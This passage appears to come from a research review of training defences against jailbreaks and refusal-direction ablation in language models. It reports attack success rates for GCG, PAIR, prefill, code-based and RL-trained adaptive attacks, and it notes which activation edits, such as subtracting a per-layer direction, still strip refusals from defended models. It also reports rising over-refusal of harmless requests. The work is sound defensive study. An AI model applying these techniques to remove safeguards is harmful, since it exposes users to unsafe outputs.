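During training, the method removes the refusal direction on about half of the passes over harmful requests. It uses a separate direction for each layer and recomputes the directions every few steps, because they shift as the weights change. The ablation covers roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. It is less clear which token positions it covers, because the formulas refer to the last token of the user's turn, while the text describes removing the direction from the activations of the whole instruction. If the formulas are right, this defence suppresses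 the direction across most layers but only locally, at one token position.

The researchers used 40 prompts to tune the method, and tried ablating all layers or only the last 75%, 50% or 25% of them. Training was often most stable with the last 75% or 50%. They do not report success rates for the four ranges, which would have directly tested the effect of scope.

Their comparison of defences on Llama 3 8B helps somewhat. The figures are averages over three judges: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 2 and a classifier for StrongREJECT.

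| Training | What it disturbs | GCG | PAIR | Global ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | Nothing | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| Continuous adversarial training | Token embeddings | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | Four layers | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | Most layers | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

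The broadest defence did best against PAIR but worst of the three adversarial methods against GCG. Its large lead against ablation is unsurprising because it was trained on that attack. The defences also differ in how they choose the disturbance. The latent adversarial training row comes from a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already released, so its training data differ too.

Refusal feature adversarial training also lowered the success rates of all five attacks on Mistral 7B (2023) and Gemma 7B (2024). On Gemma, GCG's success rate fell from 61.4% to 11.6% and ablation's from 92.8% to 18.8%. Ordinary performance hardly changed. On Llama 3, MMLU accuracy fell from 65.9% to 65.2%, and the model still answered nearly all harmless requests that look risky.

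Some GCG suffixes still succeeded against the trained Llama 3 by pushing it into Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the prompts they used to measure the refusal direction were too uniform in language. If so, covering more layers would not have helped.

### Removing it at random places

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, which spreads the ablation over both layers and token positions. It uses one refusal direction, measured before training, throughout the model. On every pass, it selects each layer with probability p, then each token position within a selected layer with probability p, so it ablates a given site with probability p². With the standard setting of p = 0.5, it ablates about a quarter of the sites, or 400 of the 1,600 in the example of Llama-2-7B with a 50-token prompt.

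The training data also include harmful requests followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to switch to a refusal. These examples simulate a prefill attack and do not involve the refusal direction.

Xie and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024. In the table, CodeAttack puts the harmful request into computer code, and "ablation" uses a direction measured on the model under attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training. Xie and colleagues don't name the judge that scored the attacks.

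| Model | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefill | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.1% → 0.2% | 24% → 2% | 86.8% → 0.4% | 92.5% → 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.0% → 0.0% | 34% → 6% | 30.1% → 0.0% | 90.4% → 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.5% → 73.5% | 82% → 8% | 95.8% → 0.2% | Not reported |
| Gemma 7B | 89.6% → 0.0% | 46% → 0% | 17.5% → 0.0% | 78.9% → 0.0% |

CodeAttack and GCG are the better tests of generalisation because the training did not simulate either attack. The results are very good except for CodeAttack on Mistral.

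The 36.9% on Llama-2 fits the prediction that global training moves refusal to another direction. Ablating the refusal direction measured on the original model no longer worked (0.0%), but ablating a new direction measured on the trained model often did. The defence had covered many sites but only one direction. Fail-closed alignment addresses this weakness by ablating all known refusal directions during training.

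On Llama 3, the new refusal mechanism was harder to remove. Xie and colleagues also attacked it with two directions built with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, and neither worked on any prompt. A direction taken from a linear classifier worked on 1.3% of prompts.

DeepRefusal changed accuracy on MMLU by less than one percentage point on all four models. Llama 3's score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and its score for conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered these scores to 70.5% and 6.27, so refusal training itself accounts for much of the decline.

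### What happens when the ablation covers fewer sites

Xie and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3 8B with different values of p. The last column is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refused.

| p | Sites ablated | GCG | Ablation, original direction | Ablation, new direction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
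| 0.1 | 1% | 34% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 22% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model had largely stopped depending on the original direction, but an attacker who measured a new one still succeeded on most requests. At p = 0.5 and above, measuring a new direction no longer helped the attacker. By then, the model may have spread refusal over several directions, though the researchers did not test this.

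More ablation gave more protection, including against GCG, but also led to more unnecessary refusals. With every site ablated, the model refused about half of the harmless requests.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to varying scope, but a low p still spreads the ablation over the whole forward pass and only makes it rarer. At p = 0.1, each site has a 1% chance of ablation, so about 72% of token positions pass through all 32 layers without any ablation of the residual stream (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). The weak protection could therefore come from too little training under attack rather than too narrow a scope. Xie and colleagues did not train a local version, which would ablate the same layer or position in every pass.

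Two other variants show that protection against GCG, an attack not seen in training, depended on more than the scope of the ablation. With global ablation but no prefilled harmful answers in training, the ASR of GCG was 50%, the same as with prefilled answers but no ablation. Only the two together lowered it to 2%.

Against the other variant, which used each layer's own direction, GCG succeeded on 68% of requests and ablation of a newly measured direction succeeded on 77.4%. The course project's results on Llama 3.1 8B also favoured using one direction at every layer. However, Yu and colleagues got good protection from separate directions that they kept recomputing. When Xie and colleagues recomputed directions within DeepRefusal, ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of requests. The two papers use different data, layers and judging methods, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

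### Training only at the tokens before the answer

Activation consistency training instead covers fewer token positions. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applies it to five recent reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a jailbreak version of it. The two may have no wording in common, but both end with the same template tokens, usually about six. Training pulls the activations at those tokens on the jailbreak version towards the ones that the original model produced on the plain request:

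loss = sum over all layers and shared template tokens of ‖activation on jailbreak − original activation on plain request‖²

In a model with 32 layers, six tokens give 192 sites. The method covers every layer but few token positions, much like the suffix objective of Huang and colleagues. It needs no refusal direction and no examples of good answers. A similar term on harmless prompts limits side effects.

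A defence that acts only on the template tokens can still affect everything the model writes afterwards. The model predicts its first new token from the last template token, so a change there can make the response more likely to open with a refusal. Each later token can also attend to the template tokens at every layer. If the activations there encode that the request is harmful, that information stays available throughout the reasoning and the answer.

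A third reason is that training changes the model's weights, which are the same at every position, so the defence is less local than it looks. As with suffixes, the scope describes where the objective measures the activations, not where the effects occur.

Shah and colleagues tested the defence with an adaptive attacker, a second language model that they trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model. They trained the attacker on 15 harmful requests and tested it on 85 held-out ones, counting a request as a success if any of 40 attempts worked. A classifier fine-tuned for StrongREJECT judged the attempts. The comparison defence trains the model to reproduce its reasoning and answer to the plain request, so it works on the output instead of the activations.

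| Model | No defence, all 100 requests | Activation training, practised | Activation training, held-out | Output training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 0% | 14% | 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 47% | 30% | 58% |

These are strong results for training at so few positions, given how many attempts the attacker had. Gemma remained fairly easy to break.

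Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that concluded in favour of complying. The defended models still refused at least 98% of the time, as judged by a simple refusal check. When Qwen3-8B was also given the first sentence of a compliant answer, it refused all 82 requests. Kwon restored few refusals by adding a vector only at the start of the answer. The two results are compatible because Kwon edited a fixed model, whereas the defensive training changed how the model processes every later token.

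The defence lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3 to 8 percentage points, more than output training did. It was also much weaker against prompt injection, in which text that the model is processing contains hidden instructions. An adaptive attacker with eight attempts succeeded on 37% to 96% of held-out examples, depending on the model.

Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to the model's gradients. On Qwen3-8B, they found that a single direction per layer accounts for much of the defence. Subtracting it at later layers cut the defended model's refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from about 95% to 1%. The effect was similar on Qwen3-1.7B and partial or absent on the other three models. A defence that stops nearly every text attack may therefore offer little protection against someone who can edit activations.

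### What this means for robustness testing

Even if global training protected better against unseen attacks, this would not prove that a model stores refusal at many sites. Suppose refusal depends on one site and the defender doesn't know which. Global training that ablates a random quarter of all sites hits that site in one pass out of four, while local training that always ablates the wrong site never hits it. Global training would then protect better even though refusal was local. Training also changes the model, so refusal may be widely distributed afterwards even if it wasn't before.

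The existing studies don't establish that global training protects better, either. None of them compares training the same model with the same kind of disturbance at one site and at many. A fair comparison would also keep the amount of disturbance equal. In the 50-token example, one version could ablate all 50 positions of a single layer in every pass, and another could ablate 50 sites drawn at random from the 1,600. A third could ablate only template tokens but vary the layers, which Shah and colleagues leave to future work. Each version would need several training runs, and then tests against attacks that the training did not simulate.

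There is good reason to test a defended model at many sites. The one-layer edits by Nanfack and colleagues succeeded or failed depending on the layer, so a model could pass a one-site test simply because the tester chose the wrong site. Testers should also measure the refusal direction again on the trained model. Llama-2 trained with DeepRefusal would have seemed immune to ablation if it had been tested with only the original direction.

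Text attacks and activation edits need separate tests, because a defence that works against one may still fail against the other. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 9.1% of requests against the model with latent adversarial training, while global ablation succeeded on 45.0%. Text attacks matter more for a model that users can reach only through a chat window, but a model with public weights has to withstand both. Detectors that read a model's activations also need testing, since attackers can optimise against the detector as well as the model.
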